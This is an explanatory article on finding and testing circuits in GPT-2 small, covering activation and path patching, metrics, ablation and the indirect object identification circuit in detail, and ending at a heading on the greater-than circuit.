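# Circuits in GPT-2: how subnetworks that reproduce the model's behaviour are found and tested

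## GPT-2 and the set-up of a circuit experiment

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that carries out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained network's internal parts to work out what procedure the network follows. Researchers have studied circuits most closely in GPT-2 small, the smallest of four language models that OpenAI described in 2019. It appeals to them largely because it is tiny compared with the models people use now, so they can overwrite each of its parts in turn, rerun it thousands of times and see what changes in the output.

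A claim that some set of parts is "the circuit" for a behaviour can be wrong. The parts may reproduce the behaviour only on the prompts researchers tried, or only when they switch off the rest of the model in one particular way. Judging such a claim requires some knowledge of how GPT-2 is built and of the choices researchers make before they find a circuit.

### GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small takes in up to 1,024 tokens of text, each a word or a fragment of one, and assigns a probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary coming next. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Any machinery it has for working out who gave a drink to whom arose because that machinery helped to predict web text, not because the model was trained for that task.

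The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, which makes 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Radford and colleagues listed its size as 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but the usual figure now is 124 million. mathemakitten gives this figure in *Add note that this is the smallest version of the model*, a proposed edit to the model's page on the hosting site Hugging Face. The higher figure is consistent with the model's dimensions. The table of token vectors has 768 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, or about 39 million parameters, and the 12 layers have about 7 million each, two-thirds of them in the MLPs.

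Every token position has a running vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. It starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position in the text. Each component takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it; researchers say that the component "reads from" and "writes to" the stream. Within a layer, the attention heads run before the MLP. The MLP processes each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at the last position into 50,257 scores, or logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them.

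Components only add to the residual stream, so an early head's output stays available to every later component unless one of them cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly, so a computational graph of the model, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output reaches another, is dense. Among the heads alone there are 9,504 pairs in different layers, and the later head in each pair can take in the earlier one's output in three separate ways.

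Those three ways are the query, the key and the value. Let x_j be the residual stream at position j. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get three short vectors, each of 64 numbers:

- query: q_j = W_Q x_j
- key: k_j = W_K x_j
- value: v_j = W_V x_j

To compute its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position up to and including i. A softmax turns these products (after a constant rescaling) into weights A_ij that sum to 1, the attention pattern. The head then averages the values with those weights and multiplies by a fourth matrix to get back to 768 numbers:

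output at i = W_O (Σ_j A_ij v_j)

The key at a position holds what other positions can match against, and the query determines which keys match. The value holds the content that the head copies from a matching position, and the output matrix determines the form in which that content enters the residual stream. Suppose the text is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At the final "to", a head might have a query that matches the key at "Mary". It would then copy the value from "Mary" to the last position, and the output matrix could turn that value into a vector that raises the logit of "Mary".

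Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this arithmetic has two separable parts. The query and key matrices determine where a head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it passes on. Researchers can record a head's attention pattern, hold it fixed, and study the second part alone, which is then a linear map.

An attention head can change the query, key or value of a head in a later layer, and the best-known result is the induction head. When token A is followed by token B in a text and A later appears again, an induction head raises the logit of B. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which has already copied information about A into the position of B. This information makes the key at B match the induction head's query at the second A, so the head attends to B and copies it. A model with one attention layer cannot do this,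 because it has no earlier head to copy the information about A. Elhage and colleagues checked their account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where the ordinary statistics of English could not help, and found that the heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token.

### Where the idea of a circuit came from

The term "circuit" is older than this work on transformers and comes from image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that neural networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They define a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, often a single neuron,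 and a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted edges between them.

Olah and colleagues' main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron at a different orientation. When they laid out the weights from a cruder curve detector to a later one as a five-by-five grid, the strong positive weights traced the shape of the curve, so one could see from the weights how the later detector worked. They then set all the weights by hand based on their understanding, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals.

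Some neurons were hard to analyse this way because they responded to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and saw them as a major obstacle, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

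Language models needed a different approach, since convolutional vision networks have nothing like an attention head. Elhage and colleagues began with toy transformers of at most two layers and removed the MLPs. They said they had had much less success with MLPs, and called the omission a major weakness of their work.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) then applied the method to GPT-2 small and loosened the definition of a circuit. It defined a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour, and allowed the nodes to be any terms in the computation. In practice it used attention heads, and noted that this is coarser than the 2020 definition, where a node is a feature. Most later work on GPT-2 small has used the coarser definition, usually with the MLPs as nodes too.

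The change makes the work far easier but a circuit less informative. The architecture defines the heads, so researchers don't have to establish that head 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9, counting from 0) exists or where it ends. But a head need not have a single meaning, since it may do one job in sentences about Mary and John and a quite different job elsewhere. Much of the evidence for circuits in InceptionV1 came from reading weights, whereas in GPT-2 it comes mainly from intervening on the running model and measuring how much worse it performs, so the conclusions depend heavily on how the experimenter sets up the intervention.

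### A behaviour and its prompts

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), the task Wang and colleagues chose. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They picked the task because it is natural English and a simple procedure solves it: output the name that is not the subject of the last clause. It is also practical, because GPT-2 small does it reliably and the answer is a single token at a known position, so the experimenter can read the result from one set of logits.

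Wang and colleagues call the right answer the indirect object, or IO, and the repeated name the subject, or S. The subject's two occurrences are S1 and S2. They generated prompts from 15 templates. In most of them, two people go somewhere or do something together, and one then gives the other an object. In a couple, they have a long argument and one says something to the other. The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each of these words is a single token, so positions stay aligned across prompts. Each template has two versions, with the subject first or second in the opening clause, because otherwise a head that always copied the second name would appear to solve the task.

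A clean prompt alone is not enough. The activations that GPT-2 computes for it contain all sorts of information: that the text is English, that a name should come next, which names have appeared, which of them appeared twice. Deleting a component damages the output if the component carries any of this. To isolate one piece, the experimenter writes a corrupted prompt that matches the clean one except in that piece. The choice of corruption decides what the experiment can find, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show with a list of alternatives for IOI. Some of them, for the clean pattern "John and Mary … John":

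| Corrupted pattern | What changes | What the experiment traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Subject and indirect object trade roles | The value and position of the indirect object |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | The names, with the grammar kept | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | What is specific to IOI, such as the repetition of a name |
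| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and none repeats | All the relevant components |

Wang and colleagues used the last kind. They filled the same 15 templates with three unrelated names, so that each sentence stayed grammatical but no longer had a single plausible answer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow changes for exploring, since these help to identify what each component responds to, and broad ones for confirming a finished circuit. The experiment can't detect a component that the change doesn't affect. For example, if both prompts call for a name, it won't reveal the components that predict a name will come next, however much the model relies on them.

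Instead of using a second prompt, researchers can add random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on several tasks and found that they can identify different components. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the largest of the GPT-2 models, the measured importance of the early-middle MLPs peaked two to five times as high with noise as with swapping one subject for another. On IOI, the two methods identified different sets of heads, and noise made head 0.10 appear to hurt the task when it actually helps.

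Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states unlike any it meets in ordinary text. They offer tentative evidence from the heads that copy the answer to the end of an IOI sentence. On clean prompts, these heads place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. Replacing S2 with the other name preserved this pattern, with the roles exchanged. Adding noise to S2 split the attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on the indirect object and 0.21 on S1, as if the mechanism had broken down rather than just received different input. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens wherever a matching token exists, which seems right for IOI because another name is always available. They do not claim that every result from noise is misleading.

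Which heads appear important also depends on which token the experimenter corrupts, even when the model, task and procedure stay the same. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S2, they missed most of the three main heads that copy the answer. Almost every technique they tried found all three when they corrupted S1 and the indirect object instead.

### Patching one run into another

With a pair of prompts in hand, the basic operation is activation patching, which replaces a component's output in one run of the model with its output from a run on the other prompt. Zhang and Nanda describe it as three runs:

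1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the outputs of its components.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the result.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the stored clean one.

If the right answer returns in the third run, the component carried information that matters. The experimenter repeats the third run for each component and plots the effects.

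This version, from clean into corrupted, is called denoising. The reverse, noising, puts a corrupted output into a clean run and measures what breaks. The two methods can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an imaginary circuit in which component C depends on components A and B. If C needs both, restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so noising finds all three components. If C needs only one of the two, corrupting A alone in a clean run does nothing, because C can still use B, but restoring either one in a corrupted run restores the behaviour. Real models contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head resembles the first case, and redundant heads resemble the second.

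Denoising therefore tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour in a corrupted run, while noising tests whether it is necessary to keep the behaviour in a clean run. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, still offers both modes, with noising as the default. It reserves overwriting with zeros for cases where no contrasting pair of prompts exists.

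An experimenter can patch the whole residual stream at a position, one layer's MLP, one head at every position, one head at a single position, or a smaller unit such as a neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting coarse and refining. Patching the residual stream shows roughly which layer and position hold the needed information, and the next step is to patch single heads. Their finest step, path patching, confines the change to chosen paths from one component to another. Ordinary patching alters everything downstream, so it cannot show whether component A affects the output only through component B, or affects it directly while B boosts or dampens the signal.

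Researchers may patch several components together when each has a small effect, but the joint effect can exceed the sum of the individual effects. When Zhang and Nanda patched windows of adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects from patching the same layers one at a time. They advise trying single layers first and attributing a window's result only to the window as a whole.

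### Measuring the effect

Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small's baseline performance on IOI over 100,000 prompts. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the mean logit difference (the right name's logit minus the wrong name's) was 3.56. But the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

The 99.3% is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right name above the wrong one, and the logit difference measures the size of that lead. Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes the right name e^3.56, or about 35, times as probable as the wrong one. But the probability of the right name depends on all 50,257 tokens, and an English sentence that ends in "gave a drink to" need not continue with a name. If the right name has a probability of 49%, a ratio of 35 to 1 gives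 the wrong name about 1.4%, so roughly half the probability must go to other tokens.

The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, which many of these experiments use, runs GPT-2 small on a sentence in which John gives a bottle of milk to somebody. The model gives "Mary" a probability of 70.07% as the next word, "the" 4.67%, "John" 4.54% and "them" 4.11%. "Mary" is about 15 times as probable as "John", but nearly a third of the probability goes to words other than "Mary".

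The logit difference is the more useful figure for studying how the model picks between two names. It is unaffected by the choice between a name, a pronoun and an article, and anything that raises both names equally cancels out. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that boosts every name in the vocabulary, which matters to the output but plays no part in choosing between "Mary" and "John". A bias towards one name does not cancel within a single prompt. GPT-2 small is biased towards "John", since the last normalisation step alone adds about 1 to its logit relative to "Mary", so the tutorial runs every prompt twice, with each name as the answer once. The logit difference averages 3.55 over the tutorial's eight prompts, close to the figure from 100,000, but it ranges from 1.72 to 5.77, which is a good reason not to base a circuit on one sentence.

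To turn a metric into a patching effect, one compares the patched run with the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda rescale the logit difference, LD, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the corrupted prompt swaps the roles of the two names, so that the logit difference falls from about 3.56 to about −3.56. A patch that raises it to 0 has an effect of 0.5. If the metric is probability, the effect is the right answer's probability in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

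Because probability cannot fall below zero, measuring it can fail to reveal heads that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has some of these heads in IOI, including 11.10. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment, the corrupted prompt had already reduced the right name's probability to about 0.03, so patching in a harmful head could lower it by only about that much. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower cut-off at −0.027. Using probability, they missed head 11.10, whose effect was −0.022, but they detected it using the logit difference, which has no lower limit. When they used three unrelated names as the corruption, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005, and they missed both of the harmful heads that Wang and colleagues had reported when they measured probability.

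The third common metric is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares the full probability distributions of two runs:

D(P_clean ‖ P) = Σ P_clean(t) log (P_clean(t) / P(t)), summed over all tokens t

KL divergence is zero when two distributions give every token the same probability, and it grows as they differ more. The patching effect is how much a patch reduces the divergence from the clean run. Zhang and Nanda consider KL divergence a reasonable choice for finding circuits, and it suits tasks that have no single wrong answer whose logit can be subtracted from the right answer's.

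They recommend the logit difference in general and advise against probability, and the case against probability is strong wherever harmful components might exist. The choice between the logit difference and KL divergence depends on the claim being tested. An intervention that lowered the logits of both names by the same amount, to far below that of "the", would leave the logit difference unchanged, although the model would no longer be completing the sentence with a name. KL divergence would reflect that change, but it would also reflect every shift among "the", "them" and "his" that has nothing to do with which name is right. Reporting only the logit difference therefore gives evidence about the choice between the two names but little about the rest of the prediction.

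### Turning a subgraph into something that runs

Patching yields a list of components. To find out what a proposed circuit does by itself, researchers ablate the rest of the model, overwriting the output of each component outside the circuit with something uninformative, usually in one of three ways. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may depend on the usual average output of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a corrupted prompt, and is the same operation as noising. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer methods that use a corrupted prompt, in part because these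 tend to keep the model closer to its normal range of states.

The results of mean ablation depend on which prompts are used to compute the average. Wang and colleagues could not use ordinary IOI prompts, because a name appears twice in every one. The average would still carry the information that a name was repeated, and the ablated components would pass it to the circuit. So they averaged over the prompts with three unrelated names. They also computed a separate average for each template, since the same position might hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

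To run the circuit, the experimenter first stores the average output of every head at every position. The model then receives an ordinary IOI prompt and computes layer by layer as usual, except that the stored averages replace the outputs of heads outside the circuit. Heads inside the circuit compute normally from whatever the residual stream now contains. The final logits are the circuit's output, which Wang and colleagues write as C(x), with M(x) for the full model's output. If the circuit is a set of edges instead of nodes, the replacement applies only along the excluded edges, so one head may pass its true output to some later components and a substitute to others.

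In this way, any subgraph defines a function, and the experimenter can compare its mean logit difference with the full model's 3.56. The function also depends on the ablation. The same set of heads behaves differently when the activations outside it are replaced with zeros than when they are replaced with averages, so its score can differ too.

The rest of the model still contributes when such a circuit runs. Wang and colleagues never intervened on the MLPs, so all 12 keep working alongside their circuit of heads. The averages also carry whatever the three-name prompts share with the real ones, including the grammar of the sentence and the expectation of a name at the end, so the circuit has to supply only the choice between Mary and John.

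## Tracing a circuit by hand: indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues identified the circuit's components by working backwards through GPT-2 small from the logits. They looked first for heads that directly affected the logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on towards the start of the model. At each stage they used an intervention to find the heads that mattered, and used attention patterns and purpose-built tests as evidence of what those heads do.

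A short procedure solves the task: list the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. This gave the researchers a rough idea of what to expect. But in a model with 144 heads, some will seem to fit almost any such explanation, so the case for the circuit depends on the tests behind each group of heads.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching is too imprecise to trace the circuit because it alters everything downstream. Path patching isolates the direct route from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits.

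The method needs two prompts. For Wang and colleagues, the original was an ordinary IOI sentence, and the new one came from the same template with three unrelated names. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store every head's output.
3. Run it on the original prompt again with all heads frozen at their outputs from step 2, except the sender, which gets its output from step 1. Let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute.
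4. During that run, work out what input the receiver would now get, and save it.
5. Run the model on the original prompt once more with nothing frozen. Overwrite only the receiver's input with the saved one, let everything after it recompute, and record the logit difference.

Suppose the sender is 5.5 and the receiver is the value input of 8.6. In step 3, the heads in layers 6 and 7 keep their old outputs, so the change in 5.5 reaches 8.6 only through the residual stream and the MLPs in between. In step 5, 8.6 runs with its altered value input and all the later heads recompute their outputs, so the logit difference shows how much this connection matters to the answer. If the receiver is the final residual stream, there are no later heads, so step 3 already gives the result.

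Wang and colleagues averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The new prompt has no repeated name, so patching a connection that the model relies on should lower the logit difference. The first two runs can be reused for every sender, and each sender needs two more. Testing all 144 heads against one receiver therefore takes at most 290 runs per batch of prompts, which is little compute for a model of this size.

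Step 3 lets the MLPs recompute, so it treats them as part of the connections between heads. An edge between heads 5.5 and 8.6 may depend on the MLPs of layers 5, 6 and 7, but a diagram of the circuit wouldn't show whether it does.

### The heads that write the answer

The first search used each head at the last position as the sender and the final residual stream as the receiver. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally raise the right name's logit relative to the wrong one's. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised the difference, so these heads normally reduce it.

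The three helpful heads place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name movers. As a first check, they measured the correlation between a head's attention to a name and how far its output pointed in the direction of that name's unembedding vector. The correlation was above 0.81 over 500 samples.

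That correlation was measured on IOI sentences, where a head that attends to Mary and a head that has identified the answer would look much alike. The second check avoids this problem by ignoring the attention pattern. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended to that position alone. They then converted the result to logits and defined the copy score as the proportion of samples in which the name was among the top five tokens. Over 1,000 samples, all three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. None of the earlier classes of head in the circuit has a comparably direct test.

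The two harmful heads also attend to names, but they write against the names they attend to, making the model less likely to predict them. Their copy score is 98% when the sign of their weights is reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the penalty in training when a prediction is wrong.

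Later work found similar roles for some of these heads outside IOI. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to rewrite each attention layer's output as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Heads 9.9 and 9.6 contributed most to features that predict a name from earlier in the text, and head 10.7 to features that lower the logit of a token that has already appeared.

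The heads differ greatly in importance. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that head 9.9 recovers 1.02 of the gap between clean and corrupted runs, 9.6 recovers 0.32, 10.0 recovers 0.11 and 10.7 recovers −0.54. One head can recover the whole gap because others lower the result. The paper classes 10.7 as a backup name mover because of its negative figure, but the reversed copy score fits a negative name mover better.

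### The heads that redirect attention

If the name movers copy what they attend to, the next step is to find out why they attend to Mary and not John. GPT-2's heads can't attend to later tokens, and both names in the opening clause come before the repetition, so the keys at those positions can't encode which name will be repeated. That information has to enter through the query at the last position.

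Franco and Crovella (2024) support this division of labour in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. They split each head's query-key matrix into one-dimensional parts and traced which earlier heads wrote into the parts that a later head was using. They found that the features head 9.9 responds to at the indirect object's position enter the residual stream very early, and that the strength of this signal cleanly separates names from other words. The key therefore seems to mark a token as a name, while the query determines which name.

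When Wang and colleagues patched paths into the name movers' queries, four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) caused a significant drop in the logit difference. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to S1, the first "John", and less to Mary. The researchers therefore called them S-inhibition heads.

From the last position, the S-inhibition heads place an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2, the second "John". They reduce other heads' attention to S1 but attend little to it themselves, so information about S1 must already be present at S2 for them to copy.

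Much of the model's choice passes through the four S-inhibition heads. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) searched for the smallest set of heads sufficient for IOI, using a threshold of 0.9 on its measure of sufficiency. Three of these four heads were enough, while no pair of heads in the model scored above 0.466. The name movers are still needed, because the S-inhibition heads affect the answer mainly by changing what the name movers attend to.

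### Separating position from name

The S-inhibition heads could redirect attention in two ways. Their output could contain the repeated name, so that the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it occurs, or the position where it first occurred, so that they attend less to that position whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues called these the token signal and the position signal, and designed an experiment to separate them.

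They ran the model on an ordinary prompt but replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with those heads' outputs on a second prompt, the donor. They used standard activation patching, which recomputes everything after the patched heads, because later name movers depend on earlier ones. By changing the order and identity of the names in the donor, they could keep or invert each signal separately, or use random names to make the token signal irrelevant.

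They summarised the results with a simple formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Position is 1 if the donor has the original position signal and −1 if it has the inverted one. Token is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. For an original prompt of the form "Mary and John … John", the six cases are:

| Donor prompt | Position | Token | Predicted | Measured |
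|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | 1 | 1 | 3.30 | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | 1 | 0 | 2.31 | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | 1 | −1 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | −1 | 1 | −1.32 | −0.99 |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | −1 | 0 | −2.31 | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | −1 | −1 | −3.30 | −3.16 |

The two signals conflict in the third and fourth rows, and position has the larger effect both times. The model still prefers Mary by 1.77 when the position is right and the name is wrong, but prefers John by 0.99 when the name is right and the position is wrong. Inverting both signals makes it prefer John almost as strongly as it originally preferred Mary, although the prompt has not changed.

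The effects of the position and token signals are also nearly additive. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.41 to 4.93, whatever the token signal. Wang and colleagues put the formula's mean error at 7% of the baseline. All six measured values exceed the predictions, by 0.14 to 0.45, so adding a constant of about 0.28 would remove most of the error. Such a constant would be consistent with a small preference for the right name that doesn't pass through the S-inhibition heads.

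*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, later used the formula as a causal model of IOI. It scores methods by the squared error between the logits the causal model predicts and those GPT-2 small produces after an intervention.

The model's weights provide further evidence for the position signal. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) split the S-inhibition heads' value-output matrices into one-dimensional components and found that one or two components in each head accounted for most of its connection to 9.9. They then replaced the output of 8.10 with a vector along one such component. The direction in which they scaled the vector determined whether 9.9 avoided the first name or the second, regardless of which name the sentence repeated. The vector came from the weights and contained nothing from the prompt, so it could not have carried the name "John".

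### The heads that detect the repetition

The S-inhibition heads copy their information from S2, so Wang and colleagues next patched paths from heads at S2 into the S-inhibition heads' values. Four heads had a significant effect, and they fell into two pairs with different attention patterns.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 back to S1, the earlier occurrence of the same name. Wang and colleagues called them duplicate-token heads. To check whether the heads also do this outside IOI sentences, they generated sequences of 100 random tokens, repeated each sequence once, and measured how much every head attended from a token to its earlier copy. Both heads ranked in the top three by this measure.

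Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the token just after S1, as induction heads usually do. On the repeated random sequences, both were among the five heads that attended most to the token after the current token's previous occurrence. Both were also among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the next token, so they copied the token they attended to as well as finding it.

To find the previous-token heads that the two induction heads rely on, Wang and colleagues patched paths into the induction heads' keys at the token after S1. They found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which also had the highest average attention to the previous token on the random sequences. Patching the induction heads' queries had no significant effect.

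To show that the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from prompts with a different position signal. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the effect was less than 8% as large. The token signal must therefore have another source. The simplest candidate is the name at S2, which the S-inhibition heads can copy directly.

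Patching the S-inhibition heads' keys instead of their values identified three more heads. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 attend weakly or diffusely to the token after S1, and head 0.10 attends diffusely to S1. Wang and colleagues included them as "fuzzy" members of the two classes and suggested that they amplify the position signal. The evidence for these heads is weaker, and 0.10 in particular did not behave as a duplicate-token head on the random sequences.

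The full circuit has 26 heads:

| Class | Heads | Main attention pattern | Receiver used to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after S1 → S1 | Induction heads' keys |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 (fuzzy) | S2 → S1 | S-inhibition heads' values; keys for 0.10 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8 and 5.9 (fuzzy) | S2 → token after S1 | S-inhibition heads' values; keys for 5.8 and 5.9 |
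| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last position → S2 | Name movers' queries |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last position → indirect object | Final residual stream |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last position → names | Final residual stream |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varied | Final residual stream, with the name movers removed |

Backup name movers are heads that contribute much more once the regular name movers are ablated. Each head in the circuit matters only at certain positions, and Wang and colleagues counted 1.1% of all head-position pairs as part of the circuit. With the other heads ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference.

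### What the circuit leaves unexplained

The circuit's largest omission is the MLPs, since the task depends on them but the circuit doesn't describe what they do. When Wang and colleagues knocked out MLP 0, the logit difference changed sign, so the model gave the wrong name the higher logit. Knocking out any one of the other 11 had little effect, but knocking out all 11 together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. MLP 0 may help build the representation of each name that later heads use, since the copy test used the residual stream just after it, but Wang and colleagues left its role for later study.

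They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. The fuzzy heads affect this attention through the keys. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 do too, but their effect through the keys is the opposite of their effect through the values. Franco and Crovella found that head 2.8 also contributes. It attends to the verb of giving and feeds both 8.6 and the previous-token head 4.11. Their tracing method needs no second prompt, so it can pick up information that IOI sentences and three-name sentences share, such as the presence of that verb, which patching from one to the other would tend to miss.

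Their trace agrees only partly with the original circuit. When they kept just the most frequent connections, it included 69% of the heads Wang and colleagues had listed, but only 52% of its heads were on that list. Some of the disagreement may come from the different prompts and from the cut-offs for counting a connection as important.

The third gap concerns what the position signal encodes, which Wang and colleagues expected to be mostly the distance between S1 and S2. As evidence, they patched the S-inhibition heads from sentences with a longer opening, which moved both names but kept the distance between them, and the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. This rules out a strong dependence on absolute position, but it doesn't establish that the signal encodes distance, because swapping the names in the opening clause changes both the distance and which side of "and" the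 repeated name is on.

Kissane and colleagues separated these two possibilities. Among their learned features for layer 5, they found three that affected the IOI answer, and all three responded to repeated tokens that had earlier come before or after "and". They then patched in the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 from prompts that had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between S1 and S2, but kept S1 on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of deleting these outputs and 100% is the result of leaving them alone. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%.

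This is strong evidence against distance as the main signal, and it suggests how induction heads might carry information about position. In "Mary and John went", the token after "John" is "went", while in "John and Mary went" it is "and". An induction head that copied the token after S1, as induction heads normally do, would therefore produce a different output in each case. This explanation is inferred from where the heads attend, and it doesn't cover the duplicate-token heads, which attend to S1 itself. Wang and colleagues had planned to check whether those heads copy positional information, but ran out of time.

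The mechanism may also depend on the order of the names more than a single circuit diagram suggests. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two distinct clusters, according to which name came first. When the subject comes first, four heads mark the other name with a feature that an automated system labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the last position, and head 9.9 attends to the name marked with it. When the indirect object comes first, head 9.9 receives more general cues about sentence structure.

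Franco and colleagues treat these machine-written labels as suggestive, but the clustering doesn't depend on them. If Franco and colleagues are right, the 26-head circuit averages over two mechanisms that share many of the same heads. "Inhibition" may also be an incomplete description. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so a query can draw attention away from John either by matching John worse or by matching Mary better.

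### Prompts that repeat both names

An explanation of a mechanism should let us predict when the mechanism will fail. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating the other name too should cause it to make mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence about the indirect object. For example, in a prompt where John and Mary go to a store and John then gives something away, they added "Mary had a good day" between the two events. The right answer is still "Mary", as a human reader would easily see.

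An extra sentence might disrupt the model whatever it said, so they also made control prompts in which the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead:

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

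The control prompts were slightly easier for the model than the ordinary ones, so the errors come from repeating the indirect object and not from the added length. This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition, but it is only modest evidence for the specific circuit. The prediction follows from the three-step procedure alone, whichever heads carry it out, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit.

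The procedure also predicts more failures than occur. If the model followed it exactly, it would discard both names and have nothing left to output, but it still ranks the right name higher on about 77% of these prompts. Wang and colleagues noticed that on these prompts the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to S2, a pattern that neither of their original sets of prompts could produce. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two, while 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10 still favour S2, which may be why the model usually gets the answer right.

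## Other circuits found by hand in GPT-2

The IOI circuit consists of attention heads, which suit the task because the answer is already in the prompt and the model only has to find the right name and copy it. Other tasks require an answer that isn't in the prompt. In the best-studied of these, a comparison between two years, the MLPs perform most of the computation.

### The greater-than circuit

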